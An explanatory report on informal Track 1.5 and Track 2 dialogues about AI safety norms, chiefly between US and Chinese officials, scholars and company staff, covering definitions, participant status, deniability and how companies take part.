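# Informal dialogues on AI safety norms among governments, companies and experts

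## What counts as an informal dialogue on safety norms

An informal dialogue on AI safety norms is a meeting in which people close to governments and AI companies discuss what developers or states should and should not do with AI, without making any commitments. The Forum for Cooperation on AI scheduled one for July 23, 2026, and sent participants Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) in advance as a briefing guide. The forum works under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was present.

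The guide dealt with official gatherings. Within about six weeks that summer, the G7 leaders had met AI executives at Évian in France, and the United Nations had brought its 193 member states to Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegates at events like these speak for their states, and other states hold them to what they say. This makes it hard to try out half-formed ideas, so people also meet informally.

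### The three tracks

Diplomats sort meetings by "track". Track 1 means official talks between governments, in which delegates speak for their state. The US–China dialogue on AI is an example; The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced its establishment on September 20, 2026. Track 2 means unofficial talks among people outside government, such as scholars, scientists and former officials. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials take part alongside the outsiders.

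The term "Track Two" dates from the Cold War. Davidson and Montville (1981), in *Foreign policy according to Freud*, argued that Americans and Russians could talk constructively at several levels, and Joseph Montville, a US Foreign Service officer, named the unofficial level Track Two. The article described it loosely as unofficial, non-structured interaction that is always open-minded and often altruistic. A more precise definition is also attributed to the 1981 article: "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations", aimed at developing strategies, influencing public opinion and organising people and resources in ways that might help resolve the conflict. Fraser (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy*, quotes this definition in connection with the 1981 article but cites a 1991 text by Montville as its source.

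Both versions presuppose a conflict. That fits meetings on AI between American and Chinese experts well enough, but people now also use the term for meetings between academics and a company's safety staff, which fit badly.

### Where the definitions disagree

Published definitions of Track 1.5 and Track 2 contradict each other on a common case, the serving official who attends in a personal capacity. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) classes meetings with such officials as Track 1.5 and reserves Track 2 for meetings with no government participation. *Regional security dialogues in Europe and in Asia* (Longhini and Zimmerman, 2021) classes them as Track 2, which it defines as dialogues that non-state organisers run and that officials attend in an "unofficial" capacity. Under its definition, Track 1.5 requires states to back the dialogue as well as attend it. The paper's two cases are the Munich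 Security Conference and the Shangri-La Dialogue in Asia, which both have wide agendas and are not meant to solve a single problem.

Fraser's definition of Track 1.5 includes officials acting in a private capacity, as USIP's does, but also people outside government who take part under something close to government instructions.

Suppose a university invites six professors and one foreign-ministry official, who speaks in a personal capacity rather than for her government. USIP would call the meeting Track 1.5, while Longhini and Zimmerman would call it Track 2. If the official stayed away but one of the professors brought talking points from the ministry, the meeting would be Track 2 under USIP's definition and Track 1.5 under Fraser's.

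Jones concedes in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that the term Track 2 "defies easy definition", but sees some strength in this because a loose concept suits many situations and can change quickly. Jones describes participants ranging from people entirely removed from official life to officials "acting in their private capacity".

This looseness can make it hard, though, to work out what happened. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the US National Security Council when talks between the two militaries broke off in 2022. "We floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues," she says, about how the talks might resume. Her quote doesn't make clear whether her colleagues attended, which the Chinese participants would have had good reason to want to know. If they did, the dialogues were Track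 1.5 by USIP's definition. If they asked scholars to raise the ideas for them, the dialogues were Track 2 and the ideas were trial balloons, which officials put forward through someone else to see how the other side reacts.

The rest of this report classifies meetings by who attends. A meeting with at least one serving official is Track 1.5, whatever capacity the official speaks in, and a meeting with none is Track 2. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) makes much the same distinction in its writing on AI. Company staff count as people outside government, although an older nine-track scheme, which Fraser also describes, puts business in a separate Track Three. "Informal dialogue" covers both Track 1.5 and Track 2. The test is harder to apply to someone at an institute close to the state than to someone with a ministry post, and participants dispute whom people at such institutes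 represent.

### Norms, and the stage before negotiation

A safety norm is a shared expectation about what developers or states should or should not do with AI, whether or not it is law. One example is that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Another is that a company should test its own model by attacking it before release.

Informal dialogues are non-binding. They can discuss norms, but they create no legal duty or formal commitment for participants or for their governments and employers. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in one such dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" over the results, so they can disown an idea or adopt it. Shultz, in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, recalls that as US Secretary of State he more than once had his department tell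 a foreign government that the US government had nothing to do with a Track 2 initiative. He worried that such efforts would confuse others about where the United States stood.

Much of the useful work in these meetings is pre-negotiation, when the parties find out whether they could negotiate, about what and on what terms. In Beran's example, she and her colleagues floated ideas about the level at which military talks could resume and the topics they would cover, and the negotiating then took place through formal channels. The first official US–China dialogue on AI, in 2024, seems to have had too little of this preparation. Ryan Hass of Brookings, a think tank in Washington, calls it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome.

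Fraser reports a division of informal dialogues into "hard" Track 2, which tries to help governments reach a political agreement, and "soft" Track 2, in which each side only tries to understand how the other sees things. Talks about AI norms include both kinds, sometimes in the same afternoon.

### What lies outside the term

A meeting can be secret without being informal, because participants in a secret negotiation can make agreements on behalf of their side. The Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization became this kind of negotiation. USIP describes them as Track 2 when they began and Track 1 by the time they ended with the 1993 accords.

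A scientific conference is mostly about what is true and what to study next, and it tends to publicise who came. SCAI (2025), a conference in Singapore, lists participants by name and employer, including OpenAI's head of safety systems and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. The line between such a conference and an informal dialogue is thin, and the same person can take part in both. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, is on the SCAI list and also on the Ditchley Statement of 2023, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) classes as a product of Track 2. The Ditchley participants were addressing a different question, how governments and developers should act, and they called for coordinated action by both.

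In lobbying, one party asks for something and another decides whether to grant it. After President Trump met President Xi in May 2026, the US government invited public comments on a new US–China Board of Trade, including on tariff changes, as Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recounts in the newsletter ChinaTalk. A manufacturer that visits officials to argue for a lower tariff is lobbying. In an informal dialogue, the same manufacturer might talk with a Chinese professor and a retired general, neither of whom can change a tariff.

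Finally, summits produce public commitments that outsiders can check. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, signed safety commitments. ITU cites a civil society tracker that, after the February 2025 deadline, listed six firms as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short of their promises. Track 2 meetings can't be assessed this way because their participants make no commitments.

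### Why AI creates a demand for such meetings

Edelman says that the technology moves faster than governments can. He admits that this is "kind of a cliché" among Americans, who have said it for years, but he thinks it matters that he now hears it from Beijing too. The record of official talks supports him. The American and Chinese governments held one AI dialogue in May 2024 and did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. Officials also lack time. Edelman remembers that when he was in government, nobody there could spend a hundred hours in dialogue on each question, so they relied on people who could.

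Governments also lack much of the knowledge. Edelman contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, saying that private companies invented AI with a lot of help from universities and that no state has a monopoly on it. Yet what the UN calls an "intergovernmental" process generally excludes companies and civil society. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that in both Washington and Beijing the people who know most about testing AI models often lack political authority, while those with authority lack the capacity to evaluate the models. Diplomats who wanted to agree on a safety test would need engineers present, and a Track 1 meeting may not include any. The Straits Times lists the absence of the private sector among the weaknesses of the alert system for AI incidents that the United States proposed to China in September 2026.

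Mistrust also makes official channels fragile. That same month three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, and China called the accusation groundless. Kimmel recalls that during the spy balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the US defence secretary's call to his counterpart on a telephone link meant for crises. Unofficial participants can keep meeting at such times, and they need not defend a position. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly there because they do not have to reach a consensus that would become public.

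The quarrel still affects these dialogues, however. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, says in the same report that Track 2 needs some government support on both sides and cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Some participants find the Trump administration less engaged with the dialogues than earlier administrations were.

Most of this testimony comes from people who run or attend such meetings, who may well be more hopeful than others. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six people from Track 2 and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for official AI talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix security holes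 in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. This is the difference one would expect if participants in informal meetings are more hopeful, but it is very weak evidence, because the sample was only thirteen people found through one man's contacts and their referrals.

### How many there are

Kimmel (September 2026) cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. In May 2024 the count was eight since 2022, including Track 1.5 dialogues, and only two of the eight focused on frontier AI safety and governance. The two counts may use different definitions, so they give only a rough indication of growth. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke, Clare et al., 2025) also finds that the number of dialogues has increased since 2023, alongside the official steps.

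The better-known ones include:

- the dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have led for seven years;
- the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which scientists from China and the West draft joint statements;
- several Track 2 discussions under the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which has worked on exchanges with China since 1972;
- a dialogue on economics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, with AI as one of its subjects;
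- Track 2 dialogues that Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes, as the author note to Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mentions;
- the Institute for Security and Technology's quiet talks in Shanghai and Beijing about loss of control over AI, which Kelly, in *Ahead of Beijing*, describes.

Any list of these dialogues over-represents conveners who publicise their work. A count of dialogues between China and the West also leaves out meetings with only Western participants.

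### From invitation to adoption

An idea for a norm that begins in one of these rooms has five steps to get through.

1. A convener, the organisation that sets the rules and usually raises the money, invites people. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* recommends those who will engage constructively, and suggests adding third countries so that Americans and Chinese are less inclined to treat the event as a zero-sum contest.
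2. The participants talk under some protection, such as the Chatham House Rule.
3. Some of them arrive at a shared idea, or at a text that they are willing to sign.
4. Somebody carries it to people with the power to act on it. This is transfer, and USIP's examples include confidential briefings and memos as well as speeches and op-eds.
5. A government or company formally adopts the norm, in a law, a joint statement or a policy of its own.

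An idea can stop at any step, and the fourth is especially hard to observe from outside. ITU asserts that Track 2 statements on AI have informed later official negotiations but gives no example. The best-known possible example is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in Track 2 talks on military AI, told NPR that only years of quiet dialogue on that topic had made the agreement possible. AI Safety in China instead credits the official dialogue of May 2024. Both could be right if the unofficial talks prepared the idea and the official ones took it up, but neither account traces how the idea passed between them.

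## Who takes part, and for whom they speak

Suppose a delegate at an informal dialogue says that her government could accept a red line (an outright ban on a use of AI) against AI-run cyberattacks on hospitals. The other participants learn something about her foreign ministry if it told her to say this, but mostly about her own views if she is a professor who likes the idea. Often they can't tell which is the case, and sometimes she prefers to leave it unclear.

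### Five kinds of participant

Apart from company employees, who must consider their employer as well as a government, the people at these meetings fall into roughly five groups. The groups differ in what they can promise, whom they report to and how easily a government can disown them.

| Participant | What they can promise | Where they can report | What a government can deny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
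| Serving official under instruction | To deliver a position and bring back an answer | Straight to the ministry | That the meeting committed it to anything |
| Serving official in a personal capacity | Her own efforts inside the ministry | To her superiors, who will probably ask | That she spoke for anyone but herself |
| Recently retired official | To raise an idea with former colleagues | To whoever still takes his calls | That he has any authority |
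| Scholar at a state-linked institute | To write a memo that officials may read | To the ministry or military body behind the institute | That the scholar's opinion was policy |
| Independent scientist | Her own research, or her signature on a statement | To the public, and to any official who asks | Almost everything, since it may not have known that she was there |

Officials who speak under instruction are the easiest participants to interpret. What they say in an informal meeting binds nobody, but the others know that it comes from their governments.

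It is harder to tell for whom an official speaks when he attends in a personal capacity. *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track 2 Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* (Kraft, 2000) reports that people generally regard this arrangement as a "polite fiction", because nobody can say where the official part of such a meeting ends. The arrangement is common, though. The Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory counts 22 US–China meetings on nuclear policy between 2004 and 2019, attended by serving officials in a private capacity and by junior and senior people from both militaries. A colonel who says he speaks only for himself still knows what his service is planning and still has to return to his job there.

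Conveners seem to prefer retired officials. Peter Jones, who wrote *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, explains why in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015). Officials are wary of ideas from outside the bureaucracy, but a former colleague has the standing to get an idea heard. He can also consider ideas that his old job would have ruled out. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* quotes a former official who took part in a US–China dialogue on AI and biological risks and describes reporting back as talking to old colleagues "over a beer". Founders Pledge is a charity that advises wealthy donors and has helped pay for several such dialogues. Former officials' access presumably fades as their old colleagues retire, or lose their posts when the presidency changes hands.

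A scholar at a state-linked institute has regular access to officials, who can also reach the meeting through the scholar. This happens outside China too. A researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London told Longhini and Zimmerman that working in informal settings "can also mean being used by governments", which have realised that think tanks are a good channel for unofficial diplomacy. Someone at Chatham House told them that Britain's Cabinet Office sometimes relies on the institute as a place for certain conversations, particularly in a crisis.

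Of those who take part, independent scientists can speak with the most authority about the facts but are the least able to vouch for what a government will do. Founders Pledge gives an example from the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. According to the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, the American scientists sometimes knew the risks in detail but had little access to policymakers, while their Soviet colleagues knew less but had better access. These differences made the two groups useful to each other.

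### How American and Chinese delegations differ

All five kinds exist in both countries, but the mix differs. IAPS, writing in 2023, expected Chinese participants in AI safety dialogues to have closer government connections on average than Americans, even at meetings with no official representatives. Its researchers thought the Chinese government probably had more political influence over universities and companies. They also cited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer funded by both the central government and the city of Beijing, which arguably had no American equivalent. They did not want to exclude anyone for this reason, but they warned that these connections could limit what Chinese participants can say and change how others interpret it.

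The nuclear dialogues have a longer record. David Santoro runs the Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu that was the main American host of one series. In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022), he names two Chinese partners, the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which has ties to the People's Liberation Army, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which has ties to the foreign ministry. Chinese officers, either retired or on leave, set up the foundation, according to *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015). Santoro says the Chinese side brought mostly "pre-cooked talking points" to the early rounds.

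The American participants also had a government behind them, though it seems to have exercised less control over what they said than China's did over its participants. The US Naval Postgraduate School helped to run the series. Pacific Forum CSIS's summary of the 2015 round lists the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, among the supporters, and officials and military officers among the about 80 people present.

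The Chinese participants also disclosed much less. Santoro acknowledges this but thinks the dialogues were still worthwhile for Washington. The United States already publishes much of its nuclear thinking, so the meetings mainly gave Americans a chance to correct misreadings of it. China publishes little, and Americans had few other ways to ask about its thinking. Who the participants were explains only part of the Chinese reticence. China had a smaller arsenal and a policy of deliberate ambiguity, so even a Chinese scholar who was completely free to speak might have thought it unwise to explain too much.

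An American can therefore expect to learn something about the Chinese government from a Chinese scholar's remarks, even if the scholar is only staying within permitted limits. American scholars' remarks are a weaker guide to their own government's views. But people tend to assume the other side works like their own. Founders Pledge has noticed in readouts, the summaries issued after meetings, that Chinese participants sometimes seem to overestimate the American executive's power over the media and the other branches of government. A participant who does so could easily mistake a well-connected American's opinion for the White House's.

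Who a government sends to a dialogue can show how much it values the talks, even when the delegates' remarks do not. Santoro recalls that from 2018 the seniority and quality of the Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue fell sharply, after which much of the funding dried up. The change in participants indicated that the dialogue had become less important to Beijing.

### Whether the tracks form a spectrum

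Founders Pledge largely sets aside the distinction between Track 1.5 and Track 2, arguing that they lie on a spectrum. In many Track 2 dialogues, both delegations explicitly understand that each has instructions from its government and will brief it afterwards. Official observers sometimes join meetings that are supposed to be unofficial. Chinese participants attend only with the permission of the Communist Party. A meeting with no serving official in the room may therefore be Track 1.5 in practice, and organisers can make it more or less official to suit the topic and the political situation.

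The term "track one and a half" had more than one meaning from the start. Kraft says that Paul Dibb introduced it for a workshop in Canberra in November 1994, which was unofficial although most participants came from armed forces or governments. People also applied it to unofficial meetings whose agendas government officials had set.

Founders Pledge bases its argument on published work and on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers. It also writes as a funder that wants to pay for meetings that influence states. Its grants include $200,000 for nuclear dialogues run by the Pacific Forum and its army-linked Chinese partner. It advises against funding Track 2 dialogues that have no connection to policymaking, arguing that a scientific conference might serve better.

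Nearly all participants probably brief a government, at least in dialogues between the United States and China. But briefing a government after a meeting is different from speaking on its instructions. Suppose two professors both write to their foreign ministry after a meeting where one gave his own opinions and the other gave the ministry's talking points. Their memos may look alike, and the professors might sit close together on a single spectrum from unofficial to official. Yet only the professor with talking points told the other side anything about what the ministry wanted. Reporting home makes a delegate a good person to talk to, but it doesn't make her words more authoritative.

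A delegate chosen by a state is not necessarily instructed by it. *Track 2 Diplomacy* (Job, 2003), a survey of Asia-Pacific security forums, reports that participants from universities, businesses and think tanks attend only as national representatives but do not necessarily advocate national policy. A listener would therefore want to know who chose the delegate, who (if anyone) told her what to say, and who will read her notes.

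### A party dialogue in Beijing and a UN expert group

On August 25, 2026, the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee held what they call the China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue. It was the third since 2023. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that about 40 participants discussed AI cooperation, trade and political trust.

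The Chinese host belongs to the ruling party rather than a ministry, but this makes little difference because the party runs the state. Liu Haixing, who heads the host organization, gave an address on the course that the two presidents had set. Officials from Chinese government departments and local governments also attended, as did experts from think tanks and universities. On the American side, Global Times mentions people from "strategic and business circles" and names only John L. Thornton, who co-chairs the Asia Society's board. The article first describes the participants as officials, scholars and business representatives "from both countries", which could mean that American officials were there, but its more detailed list includes officials only on the Chinese side.

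The presence of Chinese officials is enough to make the meeting Track 1.5, but the label doesn't show how lopsided it may have been. If no American officials came, the Chinese side could state its government's position with some authority, while the Americans could offer only informed opinion. The reporting afterwards blurred this difference. On the day before the dialogue, the American delegates met Wang Huning, China's top political adviser. According to Global Times, citing the state news agency Xinhua, "the US side" agreed that both countries should act on the consensus of building a relationship of strategic stability. The phrase may mean only the Americans in the room, but a reader who did not know who they were could take it for the position of the United States.

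Two Chinese academics the newspaper interviewed also saw different roles for the dialogue. Zhou Mi, of an academy on international trade, said it could help the two countries better understand the consensus their leaders had reached. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University said participants could explore policy space and convey proposals to decision-making departments.

The UN groups of governmental experts on cybersecurity work in "exactly the same way" as Track 2 dialogues, according to R. David Edelman, a former US official who was involved in one of the groups for years and takes part in the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua University. He says the experts tried to anticipate where policy was going and work out common understandings, which governments could then adopt or reject.

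The two settings are similar in that governments can ignore the results, but the UN experts have a different status. The UN convenes them, and the group's title includes the word "governmental", so it would be hard to call the process unofficial. Each expert's government clearly knows that she is there, though it may not stand by what she helped to write. At a Track 2 meeting, it may be unclear both whether a participant's government knows she is there and whether it will support the result. The UN groups show that participants can be open about their connection to a government without committing it to anything, if they agree beforehand that the text is non-binding.

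### What unclear status buys

Many participants nevertheless prefer some ambiguity about whom they speak for, partly because it lets them be more candid. Founders Pledge reports that Chinese participants are often likely to read prepared statements in the formal sessions and may talk more frankly outside them. An official who is nominally giving a personal view can admit that her ministry is undecided or disagrees with another ministry, which she could hardly do when speaking for her government.

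Informal talks also offer deniability. Jones recalls that John Major, as British prime minister, told the House of Commons that talking to the leaders of the IRA would turn his stomach, when his government had already begun secret discussions through intermediaries. In his memoirs, Major defended the discussions by saying he had a responsibility to find out whether the IRA's leadership was willing to move away from terrorism. If the contacts had been official, he would probably have had to choose between keeping his public position and finding out.

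Ambiguity about whom participants speak for also lets them test ideas without exposing any government to a rebuff. According to one of Founders Pledge's interviewees, if the other side reacts well to an idea, diplomats may raise it in the official talks. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* likewise reports that former officials and experts from both countries have used Track 2 to test ideas before official channels took them up, although they have met more obstacles in recent years.

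A trial balloon works best when the messenger's status leaves listeners thinking that the idea might be official. If they knew it came from a ministry, rejecting it would be an official rebuff, which a trial balloon is meant to avoid. But they might not bother to consult their own government about an idea they were sure came from one professor.

### What it costs: a worked example

Deniability makes a remark less informative to the listener. Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should change a belief, shows by how much. The numbers in this example are invented.

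Before the meeting, a listener thinks there is a probability of 0.3 that a certain government would accept a norm. Then a delegate from that country says that it could. Write *t* for the probability that she says this if it is true, and *f* for the probability that she says it if it is not. The listener's new belief should be

0.3 × *t* / (0.3 × *t* + 0.7 × *f*).

Instructed delegates mostly say such things when they are true. If the probability that they say them is 0.8 when they are true (*t*) and 0.1 when they are false (*f*), a belief of 0.3 rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 0.77.

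Private delegates rely on guesswork and hope, and they may not have heard what their government has decided. If *t* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4, the belief is only 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39.

If the listener can't tell which kind of delegate is speaking and thinks both kinds equally likely, they must average the two sets of numbers, which gives *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.25. The belief then rises to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.175), or about 0.55.

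| What the listener knows about the delegate | *t* | *f* | Belief if she says her government could accept | Belief if she does not say so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She has instructions | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| She speaks privately | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Either, at even odds | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

A listener who mistakes a private remark for one made on a government's instructions will put the probability that the government accepts at 0.77, when it should be 0.39. If he then tells his own minister that the other side is ready, the minister may make an offer and get nothing in return.

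The reverse mistake leaves him at 0.39 when he should be at 0.77, and he misses an opening or a warning. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020 Chinese officials who feared an American attack passed signals through Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues. The Defense Department took the signals seriously and offered reassurance by telephone. Treating them as academic opinion could have been dangerous.

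If the delegate is equally likely to have instructions or not before she speaks, the answer is a little below 0.58, the midpoint of 0.77 and 0.39. With these numbers, private delegates make the encouraging remark 46 per cent of the time and instructed ones 31 per cent, so hearing it lowers the probability that she has instructions from 0.5 to 0.4.

If a delegate with instructions avoids saying that her government could accept a proposal, the government very likely won't accept it. A private delegate who avoids saying so may just not know.

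Deniability depends on *f*, because a government can plausibly disown a remark only if its citizens might well have made it without its approval. As *f* rises towards *t*, the denial becomes more convincing and the remark less informative. When *f* equals *t*, the belief stays at its initial 0.3.

Additional private remarks can make up for this if they are independent. With the numbers above, about five private delegates, each with separate knowledge, would move the listener as far as one delegate with instructions. Five delegates who repeat one set of talking points, as the Chinese experts did in the early nuclear rounds, count as one private delegate.

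There is a partial solution, because a government may want to deny something to the public but not to the other side. A delegate can tell her counterpart in the corridor that her ministry asked her to raise the idea, while the ministry says nothing. The listener then gets something near 0.77 and newspaper readers get nothing. But he has to trust her account of her instructions, and her government has to trust him not to repeat it. He also can't learn much from a public denial, because governments deny contacts that exist as well as contacts that don't, as Major's speech to the Commons shows.

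### Shultz's objection and the Logan Act

George Shultz did not question the motives of most people in Track 2, but he worried that they would confuse others about the American position, and as US secretary of state he disowned some initiatives for that reason. His worry was essentially about the listener who ends up at 0.77. Jones says more exactly that the other side may come to believe a position could change when it could not. He adds that Shultz's views in office were not unusual, and that Shultz came to appreciate the uses of Track 2 after he left office.

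Documented cases of this kind of confusion misleading anyone are hard to find. The closest evidence is Shultz's disavowals, which he would not have sent unless he thought them necessary, but in the foreword to Jones's book he names no initiative and does not say that any government had been misled.

The US–China nuclear dialogues are a weaker example. After Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands in California in 2013, Chinese experts indicated that Beijing might soon be ready for official nuclear talks, and several said they would recommend them. Cossa and colleagues subtitled their report on the 2015 round *Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue*, but Beijing kept refusing official talks. Santoro does not suggest that the experts deceived anyone. They may have been sincere and made the recommendation, but an American who took their optimism as a message from the Chinese government would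 still have been wrong.

The shortage of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the meetings are confidential and a government that has misunderstood a professor has no reason to say so publicly. Still, if such confusion had regularly caused negotiations to fail, more diplomats would probably have complained about it in their memoirs.

The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for a US citizen, without the government's authority, to try to influence a foreign government's conduct in a dispute with the United States. Congress passed it after George Logan, a private citizen, went to France to calm a quarrel between the two countries. No court has ever convicted anyone under it, but Founders Pledge cites it as a reason for organisers to be very clear that they are unofficial. The law poses a problem for trial balloons because everyone involved has agreed to leave the question of authority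 vague, so an American whom an official has quietly asked to float an idea might have trouble proving it later.

Stricter laws have not stopped such meetings. Jones notes that influential Israelis were already meeting Palestinians in Track 2 settings when Israeli law forbade contact with anyone from the Palestine Liberation Organization. An American who joins an AI dialogue is more likely to face political penalties than legal ones. IAPS warns that officials may see participants as trying to influence foreign policy without authorisation, and that outsiders may think they are improperly engaging with an adversary. It notes that Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided engaging with Pugwash for fear of being accused of dealing with communist stooges.

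### Making status clearer

The obvious reply to Shultz is for participants to declare their status at the start. Each could say whether she holds a government post, whether anyone has given her instructions, and whom she will brief. Jones thinks that people in Track 2 do not represent the state and should not try to, and an opening declaration makes this hard to forget. It also prevents most trial balloons, unless the person floating one is willing to lie. Saying only "I am here in a personal capacity" is nearly useless, because people with talking points say it too. A more specific statement helps more, such as a delegate saying that she last spoke to her ministry in March and that nobody there has seen her proposal.

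Organisers can also keep governments informed, as Founders Pledge recommends, so that unofficial talks don't undercut official ones. A secretary of state who knows about a meeting can explain it accurately to a foreign counterpart, while one who discovers it later might disown it. But a government that knows about a meeting may also want to choose who goes.

Founders Pledge reports that researchers at the RAND Corporation stress inviting people of equivalent rank from each side. This avoids insult and gives each delegation someone worth talking to, but it doesn't guarantee equal authority. The director of an army-linked institute in Beijing and the director of a private one in Honolulu have the same title, but perhaps only the first can convey an army's views.

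Finally, participants can state the limits of their influence. IAPS warns that if a scientist supports a safety measure and her organisation then does the opposite, the others may conclude that she was insincere, when nobody had asked her. Similarly, a delegate who won't commit to anything may simply lack the power to do so, and it is better that the others know this before they take offence. This seems the least demanding of the four replies, though it requires people who were invited for their connections to admit how little those connections can do.

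### Closeness and independence in Asian forums

Delegates in closer contact with governments can tell others more about policy, but they may have fewer ideas that officials haven't already considered. Practitioners call this the autonomy dilemma. As Jones describes it, well-connected people can carry results to officials but may lack new ideas, while independent people may have new ideas but be ignored. The only solution he knows of is to be aware of the problem and keep the talks from becoming an exchange of official positions.

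People in Southeast Asia have argued for decades about whether participants in unofficial dialogues speak independently or for their governments. Tan (2005) used the subtitle of *Non-official diplomacy in Southeast Asia* to ask whether such diplomacy was "civil society" or "civil service". Kraft had already given reasons to suspect it was closer to civil service. He looked mainly at ASEAN-ISIS, a network of policy institutes that advises the region's foreign ministries, and found that some of its newer members were government agencies and tended to behave like government representatives.

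In 1997 Hun Sen led a coup in Cambodia just before the country was due to join ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Some members of the network drafted a critical statement. Others objected that it would breach non-interference, a principle for governments, and the network never issued it. The draft still reached some foreign ministers. The institutes' closeness to governments kept them from criticising the coup publicly, but it may also explain how the ministers got the draft.

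China went further when it joined a larger forum, the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific. Engaging China had been a principal reason for founding the council, and an unofficial body seemed a safe place to discuss Taiwan. China would join only if the council never discussed Taiwan and Taiwan had no member committee, and the other committees accepted. The convener of an AI dialogue that would be pointless without one country's delegates has similarly little bargaining power when that country's government wants a topic left out.

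Money can also influence dialogues in less obvious ways. Kraft observes that governments in the region supported Track 2 activities as long as these reinforced their policies, and could withdraw that support when politics required it. The organisers also kept inviting the same people, who had similar backgrounds and used the same jargon, and critics accused them of group-think. Some civil society groups hesitated to attend even when invited, because they feared legitimising the status quo. Kraft thought that if this continued, Track 2 would eventually become a less important source of policy ideas.

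Keeping a distance from government also carries risks. Job describes an earlier Pacific institute, the IPR, which dated from 1925. It was privately funded, did not involve serving officials and had a mandate to avoid current political problems. Its leading members still had privileged access to decision-makers, which became a liability when the political climate in the United States changed under McCarthyism. The institute closed in 1960.

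## How AI companies take part

An AI company can write an idea from an informal dialogue into its own rules as soon as its managers agree, while a government has to turn it into a law, an order or an agreement with other states, which can take years. Companies also know more than anyone else about the systems a safety norm would cover. But they compete with each other and stand to gain or lose from whatever the norm forbids.

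### What developers know and what they can promise

Governments depend on developers to tell them what the most capable models can do. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Scott Singer, who convenes Track 2 dialogues, calls frontier developers the leading experts on their own products. He wants governments to work closely with these companies while allowing for their interests.

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that it would carry little information, because companies in neither country supply what it needs. No US federal law specifically requires an AI company to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing body has an annual budget of $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's,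 although US developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China's government has much more authority over its companies, but it splits supervision among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

The employees who come to these meetings can't promise much, however. A researcher can describe a test, sign a statement in her own name or recommend a rule to her managers, but she doesn't decide when the company releases a model. At DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, that decision can go to a committee of at least seven people from management, safety, legal, policy, product and other teams, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. A DeepSeek engineer at a dialogue could at most take a proposal back to the committee. Chief executives can promise more, but only for their own company, and they can change their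 minds when market conditions change.

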